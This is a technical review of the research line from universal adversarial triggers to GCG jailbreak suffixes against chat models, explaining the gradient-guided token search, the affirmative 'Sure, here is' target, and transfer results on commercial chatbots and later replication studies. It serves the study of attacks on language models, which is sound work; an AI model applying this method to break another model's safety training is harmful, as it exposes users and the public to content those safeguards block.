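# From Universal Adversarial Triggers to GCG Jailbreak Suffixes

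## What a universal trigger is and how the search for one works

A universal adversarial trigger is a short, fixed sequence of tokens that pushes a language model toward a chosen output when added to any input of a given kind. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) introduced the term and found triggers for several types of model. For example, adding three odd words to a film review could often change a classifier's output from "positive" to "negative". In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran a closely related search against chatbots. Their method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), produces a suffix, which is a trigger placed after the user's request that makes the chatbot comply where it would normally refuse. Zou and colleagues say that the parts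 of their method already existed in very similar forms, and they credit its success to how they combined them.

Language models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. The model replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers learned in training, and computes an output from the embeddings. A classifier outputs a probability for each label, and a text generator outputs a probability for each possible next token. A loss function converts that output into a single number that is low when the output is close to some target. The gradient of the loss measures how fast the loss would rise or fall if each number in an embedding changed slightly. Developers use gradients to adjust a model's weights during training, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses gradients to adjust the input. This attack requires white-box access,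 meaning access to the weights and gradients. Someone who can only send text to a commercial model and read the replies has black-box access.

Chatbots also go through safety training, in which developers adjust the model on example answers or human preferences until it declines harmful requests. In this literature, "aligned chatbot" often has the narrow meaning of a chat model with that training.

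### One trigger, many inputs

Wallace and colleagues define a trigger by the optimization problem it solves:

$$\arg\min_{t_{adv}} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}} \left[ \mathcal{L}(\tilde{y}, f(t_{adv}; t)) \right]$$

Here $t$ is an input, $t_{adv}$ is the trigger placed in front of it, $f$ is the model, $\tilde{y}$ is the target output, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs from a collection $\mathcal{T}$, such as all positive film reviews. An ordinary adversarial attack minimizes the loss on a single text, so the attacker must solve the problem again for each new text. A universal trigger minimizes the average loss, so it can fail on some inputs and still be a good solution. The usual measure of a trigger's success is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test inputs on which it produces the target output.

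A strong text generator continues whatever the user wrote, so no single sentence can serve as the target for every input. Wallace and colleagues therefore searched for a trigger that made a whole set of texts with similar content more likely. On GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 text generator, they got similar results when they left the user's text out of the optimization. In that case the search did not need the average over inputs that defines a universal trigger.

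The word "universal" comes from research on images. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for one faint pattern that would change a classifier's label on most natural images. The pattern had to stay below a given size and change the label of a randomly drawn image with probability at least $1-\delta$. They distinguished this from the earlier finding that perturbations made for one network often fool another. Their own patterns worked across both images and networks to some extent, so they called them "doubly universal".

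The distinction between universality and transfer matters just as much for text. A universal trigger works on many inputs to the same model, while a transferable trigger is built on one model and also works on another. An attacker can compute a universal trigger once and share it with people who couldn't have computed it themselves. If triggers transfer, the attacker can build one on a substitute model without needing the target model's gradients. The equation above contains a single model $f$, so even a trigger that solves it perfectly may have no effect on any other model.

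### Why tokens make the search hard

An attacker who works on images can change every pixel slightly in the direction of the gradient, and the result is still an image. The same method does not work on text, because a point between token embeddings does not correspond to anything a person can type.

Trying every possible trigger is also infeasible. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{28}$ possible six-token triggers. Even testing every single-token change to one such trigger takes 300,000 runs of the model for each input in the batch, and this covers only one step of the search.

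One way around this is to treat the input as continuous, optimize it freely, and round to real tokens at the end, but the rounding can ruin the result. In *Detecting egregious responses in neural sequence-to-sequence models*, He and Glass (2018) searched for inputs that would make a dialogue model, which they had trained on technical-support chats, give particular ordinary or malicious replies. Optimizing the embeddings without restriction produced 95% of the ordinary replies and 7.2% of the malicious ones. With a penalty that favoured inputs resembling real words, the figures fell to 63.4% and 1.7%. Rounding to actual words reduced both to zero. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (2023) cites the same problem with "soft prompts", which are strings of embeddings trained to improve a model's performance without having to match real tokens. They perform much worse once they are replaced with the nearest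 real tokens. Wallace and colleagues tried rounding after every small step instead, but this converged more slowly than the method they adopted.

That method keeps the trigger on real tokens throughout and uses the gradient only to guess which swap to make next.

### Estimating a swap

The guess goes back to Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, who attacked a news classifier by changing single characters. If $e$ is the embedding of the current token and $e'$ the embedding of a possible replacement, then the change in the loss is roughly

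$$\Delta \mathcal{L} \approx (e' - e)^{\top} \nabla_{e} \mathcal{L}$$

that is, the new embedding minus the old one, multiplied coordinate by coordinate with the gradient and added up. This is a first-order estimate: it treats the loss as a straight slope. Its attraction is the price. One run of the model forward and one backward yield the gradient, and after that an estimate for every token in the vocabulary costs only a dot product. Wallace and colleagues made the search universal by averaging the gradient over a batch of inputs before taking the product.

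An invented example shows how the estimate works and where it goes wrong. Suppose a sentiment classifier uses two-dimensional embeddings, and we want a trigger that makes it label positive reviews as negative. The current token at the trigger's first position has the embedding (1, 1), and the gradient there is (2, −1). Three candidate tokens could replace the current one.

| Token | Embedding | Predicted change in loss | True change in loss |
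|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.2, 0.3) | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| B | (0.6, 0.9) | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| C | (0.9, 1.2) | −0.4 | −0.5 |

For A, the sum is (0.2 − 1) × 2 + (0.3 − 1) × (−1) = −1.6 + 0.7 = −0.9. The attacker wants to lower the loss, so the estimate ranks A best and C worst. Judged by the true changes, which the attacker can learn only by running the model with each token in place, B is best and A is nearly useless. A is also the furthest from the current token. The gradient gives the slope at (1, 1), and the estimate may be less accurate for candidates further from that point.

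Some papers, including those on HotFlip and GCG, take the gradient with respect to a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single one marking the token. The difference is only in notation. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) explains that looking up an embedding amounts to multiplying the one-hot vector by the table of embeddings. Each token's entry in the one-hot gradient is therefore its embedding times the ordinary gradient. In the example, the entries are 0.1 for A, 0.3 for B, 0.6 for C and 1 for the current token. Subtracting the current token's 1 from each of the other three gives the predictions in the table.

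Cardoso and colleagues measured how accurate the gradient estimate is for GCG on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, though they were searching for prompts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside the network, not for jailbreaks. Among the swaps on GCG's shortlist, the helpful ones were spread almost evenly across the gradient ranks, so a better rank hardly improved a swap's odds of helping. The top ranks did account for a disproportionate share of the total gain. When they instead drew candidates from the model's own next-token predictions, many helpful swaps had poor gradient ranks, and those at the very bottom were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens. A search for jailbreak suffixes may have a somewhat different error pattern. Still, the ranking is good enough for drawing up a shortlist, but too noisy to be a good basis for the final choice.

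### From HotFlip to GCG

HotFlip makes its final choice using the estimate alone, so in the example it takes A and gains 0.1. (It was built to raise the loss on the correct label, so the signs are reversed, but the logic is the same.) HotFlip can also run a beam search, which keeps several partly edited texts at once and recomputes the gradient after each edit, but Ebrahimi and colleagues still score each text by adding up estimates, without measuring the real losses. HotFlip searches more widely than several of its successors, because it compares every character at every position in the text. Suppose the trigger in the example has a second position, where a token D has a predicted change of −0.5 and a true change of −0.8. HotFlip would consider D but still choose A, because A's predicted change is −0.9.

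He and Glass added the missing check. Their algorithm works on one position at a time. It uses the gradient to shortlist about one percent of the vocabulary, runs the model on each shortlisted word, and keeps the one with the lowest actual loss if it improves on the current word. In the example it picks B. Their goal was close to that of the later jailbreak work, since they wanted inputs that would make a dialogue model give insulting or malicious replies. However, they searched for the whole input, whereas a trigger has to work alongside text someone else wrote. Their models also had no safety training to overcome.

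The 2019 search already checked several candidates at each position, though short accounts of this history can leave the impression that this began with AutoPrompt or GCG. *GlitchMiner* (2024), for example, describes GCG as HotFlip extended with "multi-candidate token selection", similar to AutoPrompt. Wallace and colleagues go through the trigger from left to right, take the top candidates by estimate at each position, and try each of them in every sequence the beam currently holds. They then cut the beam back to size by keeping the sequences with the smallest loss on the current batch. They note in an appendix that He and Glass had suggested something similar. They report that checking more candidates greatly improved results. The beam mattered less, helping a good deal against question-answering models but little or not at all against classifiers. For GPT-2 and for word-level sentiment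 they used a beam of one, so the search simply shortlists candidates at each position, checks them and keeps the best. In the example, it chooses B at the first position before moving to the second.

*AutoPrompt* uses nearly the same loop for a different purpose. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, including Wallace, (2020) wanted to find out what fill-in-the-blank language models know, so they searched for tokens that would lead a model to label the sentiment of a sentence or supply a fact. They call their procedure a variant of the 2019 search. At each step it approximates the gain from changing one trigger token, shortlists the top candidates, and evaluates each one exactly. The shortlist and the evaluation use different batches of data, which gives some protection against swaps that help only on the examples used to find them. AutoPrompt's formula also leaves out the old embedding, which doesn't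 affect the ranking because it shifts every candidate's estimate at a given position by the same amount. With this formula, the toy search still picks B if it is working on the first position.

Two methods of 2023 took this loop and changed different parts of it. The first is Autoregressive Randomized Coordinate Ascent (ARCA), by Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*. ARCA searches over the prompt $x$ and the output $o$ together. An auditor may want any harmless-looking prompt that leads to any toxic completion, without naming the completion beforehand, so the method maximizes

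$$\phi(x, o) + \lambda \log p(o \mid x)$$

where $\phi$ scores how well the pair fits the behaviour in question, and the second term, with weight $\lambda$, rewards outputs that the model would really produce from that prompt.

The usual estimate fails when the search includes output tokens. The gradient at an output token reflects how that token affects later tokens, but not how likely the token itself was given the earlier ones. For the last output token, the gradient of the log-probability is zero. Jones and colleagues therefore split the score into two parts. The autoregressive term is the log-probability of the output up to and including the candidate token, and a single forward pass gives it exactly for every candidate. They use a first-order estimate only for the rest of the score, which covers the later tokens and $\phi$.

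They also changed how the gradient is estimated. Earlier methods take it at the current token, while ARCA averages it over several randomly drawn tokens. In the toy example, suppose two random tokens have gradients (1.6, −0.8) and (0.8, −1.2). Their average is (1.2, −1), and the predicted changes become −0.26 for A, −0.38 for B and −0.32 for C, which is the right order. These gradients were chosen to illustrate the method, and a real average could easily give the wrong order. Jones and colleagues conjecture that averaging reduces the variance of the estimate and describes the loss better far from the current token. When the output is fixed in advance, the autoregressive term doesn't affect the ranking, so they attribute ARCA's advantage over AutoPrompt in that setting to the averaging alone. After ranking the candidates, ARCA evaluates the best ones exactly, and it still works on one position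 at a time.

GCG still uses the ordinary gradient at the current token, but it considers every position in the suffix at each step. It makes a shortlist of replacement tokens for each position, picks a random batch of swaps from across the shortlists, measures the actual loss for each, and makes the best swap in the batch. In the example, D gets onto the shortlist for the second position, where A's inflated estimate can't crowd it out. If the random batch includes D, the exact check gives −0.8 for D and −0.6 for B, so GCG chooses D. A one-position search would probably also reach D one step later, but B would already be in place by then, which might change how much D lowers the loss. GCG can therefore change any position, as HotFlip could, while also checking the actual loss, which HotFlip did not do. Zou and colleagues call the difference from AutoPrompt "seemingly minor" but report that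 it had a surprisingly large effect with the same number of model runs per step.

Zou and colleagues describe GCG as "a simple extension of the AutoPrompt method", not of ARCA, although HotFlip, AutoPrompt, ARCA and GCG appeared in that order. They mention ARCA as a method they did not use, and think a version of it that considered all positions would probably improve on GCG. ARCA and GCG both start from AutoPrompt's loop, and a single algorithm could in principle combine ARCA's better estimate with GCG's wider choice of positions.

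### The target: an affirmative opening

GCG departs further from the 2019 work in what it searches for. Zou and colleagues reject the obvious target for a jailbreak, the forbidden answer itself, for two reasons. A request has many possible answers, and the one an attacker writes down may be an unlikely one for the model. An answer to one request is also useless as a target for the next, and the aim is a suffix that works for all of them.

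Instead they target the first few words of a compliant reply, an opening that agrees and restates the request, on the pattern of "Sure, here is" followed by whatever the user asked for. If $x$ is the user's request with the suffix attached, and $y^{*}$ is that opening, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p(y^{*} \mid x)$$

which falls as the opening becomes more probable. The loss ignores everything after the opening. Zou and colleagues rely on the idea, already familiar from hand-written jailbreaks, that a model which has begun to comply will tend to carry on. The restated request does real work in this. If the target were only the word "Sure", a suffix could succeed by changing the subject to something harmless, and the model would cheerfully agree to that.

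To make the suffix universal, they add up the losses over a set of requests, each with its own opening, and to encourage transfer they add them up over several models as well. For a suffix $s$, requests $x_j$ with openings $y_j^{*}$, and models $m$, the quantity to minimize is

$$\sum_{m} \sum_{j} -\log p_m(y_j^{*} \mid x_j, s)$$

The inner sum corresponds to the average over inputs in the 2019 definition. Zou and colleagues found it better to add each new request only once the suffix worked on the earlier ones. The outer sum also has a precedent. In some experiments, Wallace and colleagues averaged gradients over two models, or built the trigger on two copies of one model with different random seeds, partly to help it transfer to other models. Adding gradients across models is straightforward when the models divide text into the same tokens, because each entry in the one-hot gradient then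 refers to the same token in every model. The attacker must be able to compute gradients for every model in the sum, so the sum can't include a closed commercial chatbot, and a suffix that works on one was never optimized for it.

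## The attack experiments from 2019 to 2023

In 2019, Wallace and colleagues tested whether triggers worked on models they had not used in the search. They did this for every task they attacked, and the results varied a great deal from one task to the next.

### Labels and answers

"Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP" begins with attacks on sentiment classifiers. The search for triggers excluded words that carry sentiment, since putting "amazing" in front of a negative review would prove little. A three-word trigger cut one classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, and another cut its accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers were more effective, with accuracy on positive reviews falling to 46% for one word and 13% for ten.

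In the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), a model has to decide whether the first sentence of a pair entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Wallace and colleagues added a single word to the front of the second sentence. They searched for that word using gradients from two models and held out a third, which used a different kind of word embedding. On pairs whose correct label was entailment, the three models' average accuracy fell from 89.94% to 0.55%. The word "nobody" made one model label 99.43% of these pairs as contradictions. The held-out model's accuracy fell the most, by about 90 points on average over the five best trigger words, compared with about 89 for each of the other two. Contradiction pairs were much harder to attack, and the five best words lowered the models' accuracy on them by only 8 to 19 points.

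This is the strongest transfer in the 2019 experiments, but all three models were trained on the same sentence pairs. Most of the trigger words are associated with one label in that data, and an attacker could find such words by counting, without using gradients. Putting "no" in front of the second sentence cut one model's accuracy on entailment pairs to 2.26%.

Triggers transferred much less evenly in reading comprehension. In SQuAD, a standard dataset for this task, a model reads a paragraph and a question, then marks a stretch of the paragraph as its answer. Wallace and colleagues planted the answer they wanted inside the trigger, put the trigger in front of every paragraph, and counted a success only when the model picked exactly the planted words. They built the triggers on BiDAF and tested them on three other models: QANet, which has a different architecture, and two variants of BiDAF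 that represent words differently. As a baseline, they used the planted answer without the words the search had put around it.

| Question | Text added | BiDAF (source) | QANet | ELMo variant | Character variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | Trigger | 31.6% | 14.2% | 49.7% | 20.6% |
| Why | Answer alone | 0.6% | 3.2% | 12.9% | 0.0% |
| Who | Trigger | 48.3% | 21.9% | 4.2% | 15.4% |
| Who | Answer alone | 13.8% | 14.5% | 1.0% | 10.4% |
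| When | Trigger | 44.0% | 20.8% | 31.4% | 18.0% |
| When | Answer alone | 28.6% | 19.2% | 26.5% | 7.7% |
| Where | Trigger | 46.7% | 9.4% | 5.9% | 9.4% |
| Where | Answer alone | 16.9% | 5.4% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

The "why" trigger, whose planted answer was a phrase about killing Americans, scored 31.6% on its source model and from 14.2% to 49.7% on the three others. It therefore did better on one of them than on its source model, though with only 155 "why" questions, each figure has a margin of error of roughly 5 to 8 points. The "where" trigger fell from 46.7% to below 10% on all three. The "when" trigger scored 20.8% on QANet, but the baseline, the planted date alone, scored 19.2%, so the search added almost nothing that transferred to that model.

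Wallace and colleagues then rebuilt the triggers using two copies of BiDAF trained from different random starts. For "who", "when" and "where" questions, this raised seven of the nine transfer rates and lowered two, and it made the triggers somewhat less effective on the source model. The largest gain was for the "where" trigger on the ELMo variant, from 5.9% to 30.7%. For "why" questions, the search returned the same trigger as before.

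The abstract gives a much higher number, 72% of "why" questions. The only result that matches it is 72.9% on the ELMo variant, which came from deleting words from the trigger, querying that variant each time, and keeping the version that worked best. The unmodified trigger had a transfer rate of 49.7%, so the difference shows what an attacker with black-box access can gain by tuning a trigger to its target.

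### Racist text from GPT-2

Wallace and colleagues built a six-token trigger on the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, using a set of racist statements as the target. The search returned a mostly nonsensical string that ends with the name of a racial group. They labelled 100 sampled continuations by hand, and 63% contained an explicitly racist statement. The same trigger gave 58% on the 345-million-parameter version. The group's name alone does not explain this, because prompting with only the name led to explicit racism in just 2% of 100 samples. GPT-2 also still produced vile text when they replaced the name with another group's.

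The exact percentages deserve some caution, because Wallace and colleagues call such labels highly subjective and the four label shares they report for the smaller model add up to 110%. A bigger limitation is that the samples began from the trigger alone, with no user text. They print examples in which the trigger also worked in front of an innocent opening, but give no success rate for that case. The 63% therefore measures how reliably one prompt produces racist text, and is little evidence of universality. The transfer result concerns two sizes of the same model.

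### Toxic completions from GPT-2 and GPT-3

In March 2023, Jones and colleagues tested their ARCA search on online comments of one to three tokens that at least half of the human annotators had judged toxic. For each comment, the search had to find a prompt that a 762-million-parameter GPT-2 would complete with exactly that comment, and the prompt could not reuse the comment's words. They compared ARCA with AutoPrompt and with GBDA, an earlier attack that adjusts a probability distribution over tokens instead of swapping one token at a time. They ran each method five times per comment. On three-token comments, ARCA's normalized success rate was 58%, compared with 29% for AutoPrompt and 4% for GBDA.

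"Normalized" means the rate excludes every comment for which no run of any method found a prompt. This is reasonable because GPT-2 may never produce some comments as its most likely completion, whatever the prompt, but it raises the rates of all three methods. Across all three-token comments, each method failed more often than it succeeded. Normalization divides every method's rate by the same number, so the two-to-one lead over AutoPrompt is sounder evidence than the 58% figure.

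In a harder test, the search had to find a harmless prompt together with any toxic completion. ARCA reliably found such pairs, while AutoPrompt found none. Jones and colleagues did not look for universal triggers in either test, since each prompt only had to produce its own completion. GPT-2 also had no safety training to overcome.

To test transfer, they also took 100 three-token prompts that GPT-2 completes with a two-token toxic comment and gave them to davinci-002, a version of GPT-3. GPT-3 produced the same comment for 4% of the prompts and the same first token for 50%. Its output was toxic for 20% of the prompts according to the main text, or 21% according to the appendix.

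Zou and colleagues later cited this as roughly half of the prompts transferring, which is correct only if a matching first token counts as transfer. Jones and colleagues were looking for toxic output, and by that measure the rate was 20%. Even that may overstate transfer, because some of ARCA's prompts contained obscenities, and GPT-3 may well have continued them in the same vein even if no one had optimized them on GPT-2.

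### Text attacks fail on an aligned model

Three months later, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, used ARCA and GBDA to attack chat models. A chat program puts the earlier conversation before the user's message and adds a marker after it to open the model's turn, so the attacker doesn't control the last tokens before the reply. Jones and colleagues had controlled those tokens, which makes an attack much easier. Carlini and colleagues took harmless conversations from a public dataset, let each attack change up to thirty tokens, and tried to make the model produce a chosen toxic phrase of one to three tokens.

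Carlini and colleagues tested three models: GPT-2, a LLaMA model that they describe as trained to chat but not aligned, and Vicuna, an open chatbot made from LLaMA that they treat as aligned. With its tokens after the user's question, ARCA succeeded in 84% of cases on GPT-2, 61% on LLaMA and 8% on Vicuna. With its tokens before the question, the rates were 67%, 2% and 6%. GBDA did not exceed 16% even on GPT-2. They did not rerun the 2019 trigger search because they regarded ARCA as a stronger and more general version of it. Their test for success was lenient, since they counted any reply that contained the toxic phrase, including a Vicuna reply that had swearing followed by a claim to be kidding.

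The 8% is not good evidence that alignment training is a defence, because LLaMA had no such training and resisted just as well when the tokens came before the question. Carlini and colleagues thought that either the models were robust or the attacks were weak, and they designed a test to find out which.

The attacks were tested on problems known to have a solution. For each problem, a brute-force search tried up to a million token sequences in front of a fragment of Wikipedia text and recorded which token GPT-2 produced next. The target was a next token that came up only about once in a million tries, and an attack passed if it found any sequence that made GPT-2 produce it. ARCA passed 11.1% of these tests, and 30.6% when it could use ten times as many tokens as the known solution. GBDA passed 3.1%, and 9.5% with the extra tokens. Because the attacks miss so many known solutions on GPT-2,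 which is an easier target than Vicuna, their failures on Vicuna are weak evidence that Vicuna can resist attack.

The test shows only that these attacks would probably have missed a weakness in Vicuna, not that Vicuna has one. To look for evidence of an actual weakness, Carlini and colleagues turned to models that accept images as well as text, because an attacker can follow the gradient in an image without having to use real tokens. By altering the image, they made every such model they tested produce the chosen toxic text in every trial. They conjectured that a better text attack would do the same to aligned models that accept only text. Carlini and Nasr also co-wrote the GCG paper, which came out the following month.

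### GCG on the models it was built on

Zou and colleagues created a test set, AdvBench, with 500 harmful strings for a model to produce word for word and 500 harmful requests for it to carry out. They wrote some examples by hand and used an uncensored language model to generate more. For the requests, a reply counted as a success if it made a reasonable attempt at the task. Deciding this sometimes required human judgment. To test universality, they built one suffix using 25 requests and tried it on 100 others.

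| Task | Vicuna-7B: GCG | Vicuna-7B: AutoPrompt | Llama-2-7B-Chat: GCG | Llama-2-7B-Chat: AutoPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produce an exact string | 88% | 25% | 57% | 3% |
| Comply with one request, using a suffix built for it | 99% | 95% | 56% | 45% |
| One suffix, on the 25 requests used to build it | 100% | 96% | 88% | 36% |
| One suffix, on 100 held-out requests | 98% | 98% | 84% | 35% |

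On Llama-2-7B-Chat, an aligned chatbot from Meta, GCG's suffix worked on 84% of the held-out requests and AutoPrompt's on 35%. The comparison is fair because Zou and colleagues gave both searches the same affirmative target and the same requests. PEZ, which optimizes embeddings and repeatedly rounds them to real tokens, worked on at most 1% of requests on this model, and GBDA worked on none.

GCG and AutoPrompt tied at 98% on Vicuna. Carlini and colleagues had reached at most 8% on Vicuna with ARCA, which had beaten AutoPrompt in the tests by Jones and colleagues. The Carlini and Zou experiments differ in several ways, most obviously in their goals. Carlini and colleagues needed a particular toxic phrase, whereas Zou and colleagues accepted any reply that complied. The new target therefore probably accounts for more of the improvement on Vicuna than the new search does. When the goal was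 an exact string, the search mattered a great deal even on Vicuna, where GCG succeeded 88% of the time and AutoPrompt 25%.

In the table, a suffix shared by 25 requests worked on 88% of them on Llama-2, while suffixes built separately for single requests worked on only 56% of 100. This is surprising, because each separate suffix had to work on only one request. GCG is a noisy search, so its failure to find a suffix for a request is weak evidence that none exists, much as Carlini and colleagues had argued about the earlier attacks.

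### Transfer to commercial chatbots

For the transfer tests, Zou and colleagues built three suffixes on the same 25 requests. Two came from separate runs on a pair of Vicuna models, and the third from a run that added two models from another open family, Guanaco. They then tried the suffixes on 388 other requests. On several open models that had played no part in the search, the best of the three succeeded close to 100% of the time. The commercial models gave a wider range of results. ("Claude 1" in the table is Claude Instant 1.)

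| Added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| A plain instruction to begin with "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes joined into one | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
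| Ensemble: any of the above suffixes works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

With the best short suffix for each model, GPT-3.5 complied with 47.4% of the requests, GPT-4 with 34.5%, Claude 1 with 37.6%, Claude 2 with 1.8% and PaLM-2 with 36.1%. These figures come from more than one suffix, and the one used for GPT-4 was built on Vicuna alone. An attacker who had to choose one suffix for all five models would have got 29.1% on GPT-4 with the suffix built on Vicuna and Guanaco. GPT-4 also complied with 8.0% of the requests without a suffix, so the suffix does not account for the whole 34.5%.

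The attack success rate on Claude 1 rose from 2.6% to 37.6% when Guanaco was added to the models used to build the suffix. This suggests that building suffixes on more varied models helps, but the result comes from a single run that produced one suffix, so nobody can say how much of the increase came from the extra models and how much from a lucky search.

Joining the three suffixes produces one longer fixed string, which is still a universal trigger by definition. It was the strongest single string on GPT-3.5, at 79.6%, but did worse than the short suffixes on GPT-4 and PaLM-2. Zou and colleagues found that GPT-4 more often failed to understand the longer input and asked for clarification.

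For the ensemble figures, Zou and colleagues tried the three short suffixes and the joined one in turn on each request, and counted a success if any of the four worked. This is a sensible measure of the risk from an attacker who can try several times and recognize a good answer, but not of how well one universal suffix works. On PaLM-2, the ensemble reached 66.0%, though no single string exceeded 36.1%.

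PaLM-2 also had more chances to fail. The GPT and Claude models gave one deterministic reply per prompt, but Zou and colleagues sampled eight replies from PaLM-2 and counted a success if any of them complied. The 66.0% success rate is therefore based on up to 32 replies per request. The 36.1% for one suffix is based on up to eight, so it is also hard to compare with the other columns. The one-suffix success rate per reply could be anywhere from about 5%, if every request had the same chance of success on each try, to 36.1%, if PaLM-2 always complied with some requests and never with the rest.

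The headline numbers elsewhere in the paper don't all match the table. The introduction gives success rates of "up to 84%" on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the overview of results gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, and a later summary puts GPT-4 at over 50%. The table has 86.6% and 46.9%, and both are ensemble figures. The 66% for PaLM-2 and 2.1% for Claude 2 do match the table, but they are also ensemble figures. A reader who sees only the headlines could easily conclude that one suffix broke GPT-4 more than half the time, when the best single suffix in the table succeeded about a third of the time.

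Some of the paper's other successes required manual work. The printed example of Claude 2 complying relied on a hand-written exchange before the harmful request. On GPT-3.5, one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that the suffixes had failed on, and the model then complied with nearly all of them. These cases show that a suffix can help with a manual jailbreak, but they don't count toward the transfer rates of the suffixes alone.

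Zou and colleagues told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about their results before publication, and expected the examples they published to stop working. Newer commercial models have mostly done better against transferred GCG strings. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that strings built on a small Qwen model succeeded less than 2% of the time against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 when placed in material that an AI agent reads.

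## Attempts to reproduce transfer between models

Zou and colleagues concluded that transfer was "pervasive across the models we studied". Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, ran the same search, tested the results on a wider set of open models, and found that the suffixes often failed to transfer.

Their title is confusing because they used "universal" to mean that a trigger built on one model works on others, which is transfer. They did not dispute that one trigger can work on many requests to the same model, and some of their own experiments support it. Meade, Patel and Reddy dropped that title in the peer-reviewed version, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (August 2025), and called triggers "not consistently transferable", meaning that a trigger built on one set of models fails on most others. A trigger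 that worked on a third of the other models would still fit this conclusion.

### The test on 13 open models

Meade and colleagues used GCG to build three suffixes on each of three sets of source models: Vicuna-7B alone, two sizes of Vicuna, and two sizes each of Vicuna and Guanaco. Zou and colleagues had found that all three sets produced transferable suffixes. Meade and colleagues tested their suffixes on 13 open chat models with at most 13 billion parameters each. They used the same 25 requests for building and testing, so they tested transfer to new models but not to new requests.

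Six of the 13 models had gone through preference optimization, which trains a model on comparisons between better and worse answers, using methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO). Meade and colleagues call these APO models, for "Aligned by Preference Optimization". They were two sizes of Llama-2-Chat, two sizes of Google's Gemma, and two versions of Starling-7B. AFT models, for "Aligned by Fine-Tuning", learned to refuse only from example answers.

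Some chat models comply with harmful requests without any attack. Koala-7B, for instance, gave harmful answers to 32% of the AdvBench requests with no suffix. Meade and colleagues therefore measured how much each suffix added:

$$\Delta\mathrm{ASR} = \max(0,\; \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{with trigger}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{without trigger}})$$

Setting negative values to zero can only raise an average, so it cannot be the reason for a low one.

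Meade and colleagues also judged success differently, using Llama-Guard, a classifier that labels replies as harmful or harmless. Zou and colleagues describe a success as a reasonable attempt at the task, but Meade and colleagues report that the 2023 evaluation searched replies for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry". Any reply without such a phrase counted as a success, even if it was useless. In one of Meade and colleagues' examples, Starling responds to a request for shoplifting instructions with "Sure" and then gives advice on avoiding theft. Llama-Guard's agreement with human labels on 256 replies had a Cohen's kappa of 0.72, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. However, it may flag a reply for toxic language even if the reply doesn't answer the request.

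The mean ΔASR was close to zero on all six APO models, whichever source models the suffixes came from. Among the non-APO models, suffixes from two of the three source sets transferred somewhat to MPT-7B-Chat, and suffixes built only on Vicuna transferred to Guanaco-7B and Koala-7B, but OpenChat-3.5-7B resisted transfer.

Meade and colleagues then built suffixes on the APO models themselves, and these did not transfer consistently either. Suffixes built on Llama-2-7B-Chat failed on Llama-2-13B-Chat, and those built on the 13B model failed on the 7B model. The second failure is not very informative, because the 13B suffixes barely worked on the 13B model itself, with a mean ΔASR of 4.0. Two of the three had no effect, so the third must have worked on about 3 of the 25 requests.

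Two other attacks, BEAST and AutoDAN, gave similar results. BEAST extends a suffix token by token using the model's own predictions, and AutoDAN evolves readable jailbreak text through repeated mutation. Prompts built on Vicuna with either method transferred inconsistently, and did especially badly on the APO models. The BEAST result is weak evidence because its suffixes rarely worked on Vicuna-7B itself, which left little success to transfer. They succeeded on only 33.3% of requests there, where BEAST's developers had reported 95.0%. The AutoDAN result is more informative. Judged by refusal phrases, its prompts succeeded 46.7% of the time on Vicuna-7B, 97.3% on Guanaco-7B and never on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

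### What did replicate

Meade and colleagues stress that their results do not contradict the 2023 figures from Zou and colleagues. To check, they repeated the earlier setup. They built suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco using randomly chosen AdvBench requests, tested them on 388 new requests, scored the responses by matching refusal phrases, and took the best of three suffixes for each model. They got results similar to the 2023 figures on the four models they compared, which were Vicuna-7B, Vicuna-13B, Guanaco-7B and MPT-7B-Chat. They saw no transfer to Llama-2-7B-Chat, for which they found no published transfer result from 2023.

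They conclude that the two studies disagree because theirs covers a wider range of models, not because of the judge or the set-up. This is a good argument for Llama-2-7B-Chat, since suffixes that worked on the shared models failed on it under the same rules. But the study is a weak test of whether transfer replicates, because Vicuna and Guanaco were the source models and MPT-7B-Chat was the only one of the four that the search had not used.

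Overfitting may have reduced transfer in the main experiment by Meade and colleagues, whose searches averaged about 1,730 steps, compared with 500 in 2023. Zou and colleagues found that a long search can overfit a suffix to its source models. In one run, success on black-box models rose during the first half and then declined. But Llama-2-7B-Chat also resisted the suffixes from the 500-step replication, so overfitting in the longer runs is not the whole explanation.

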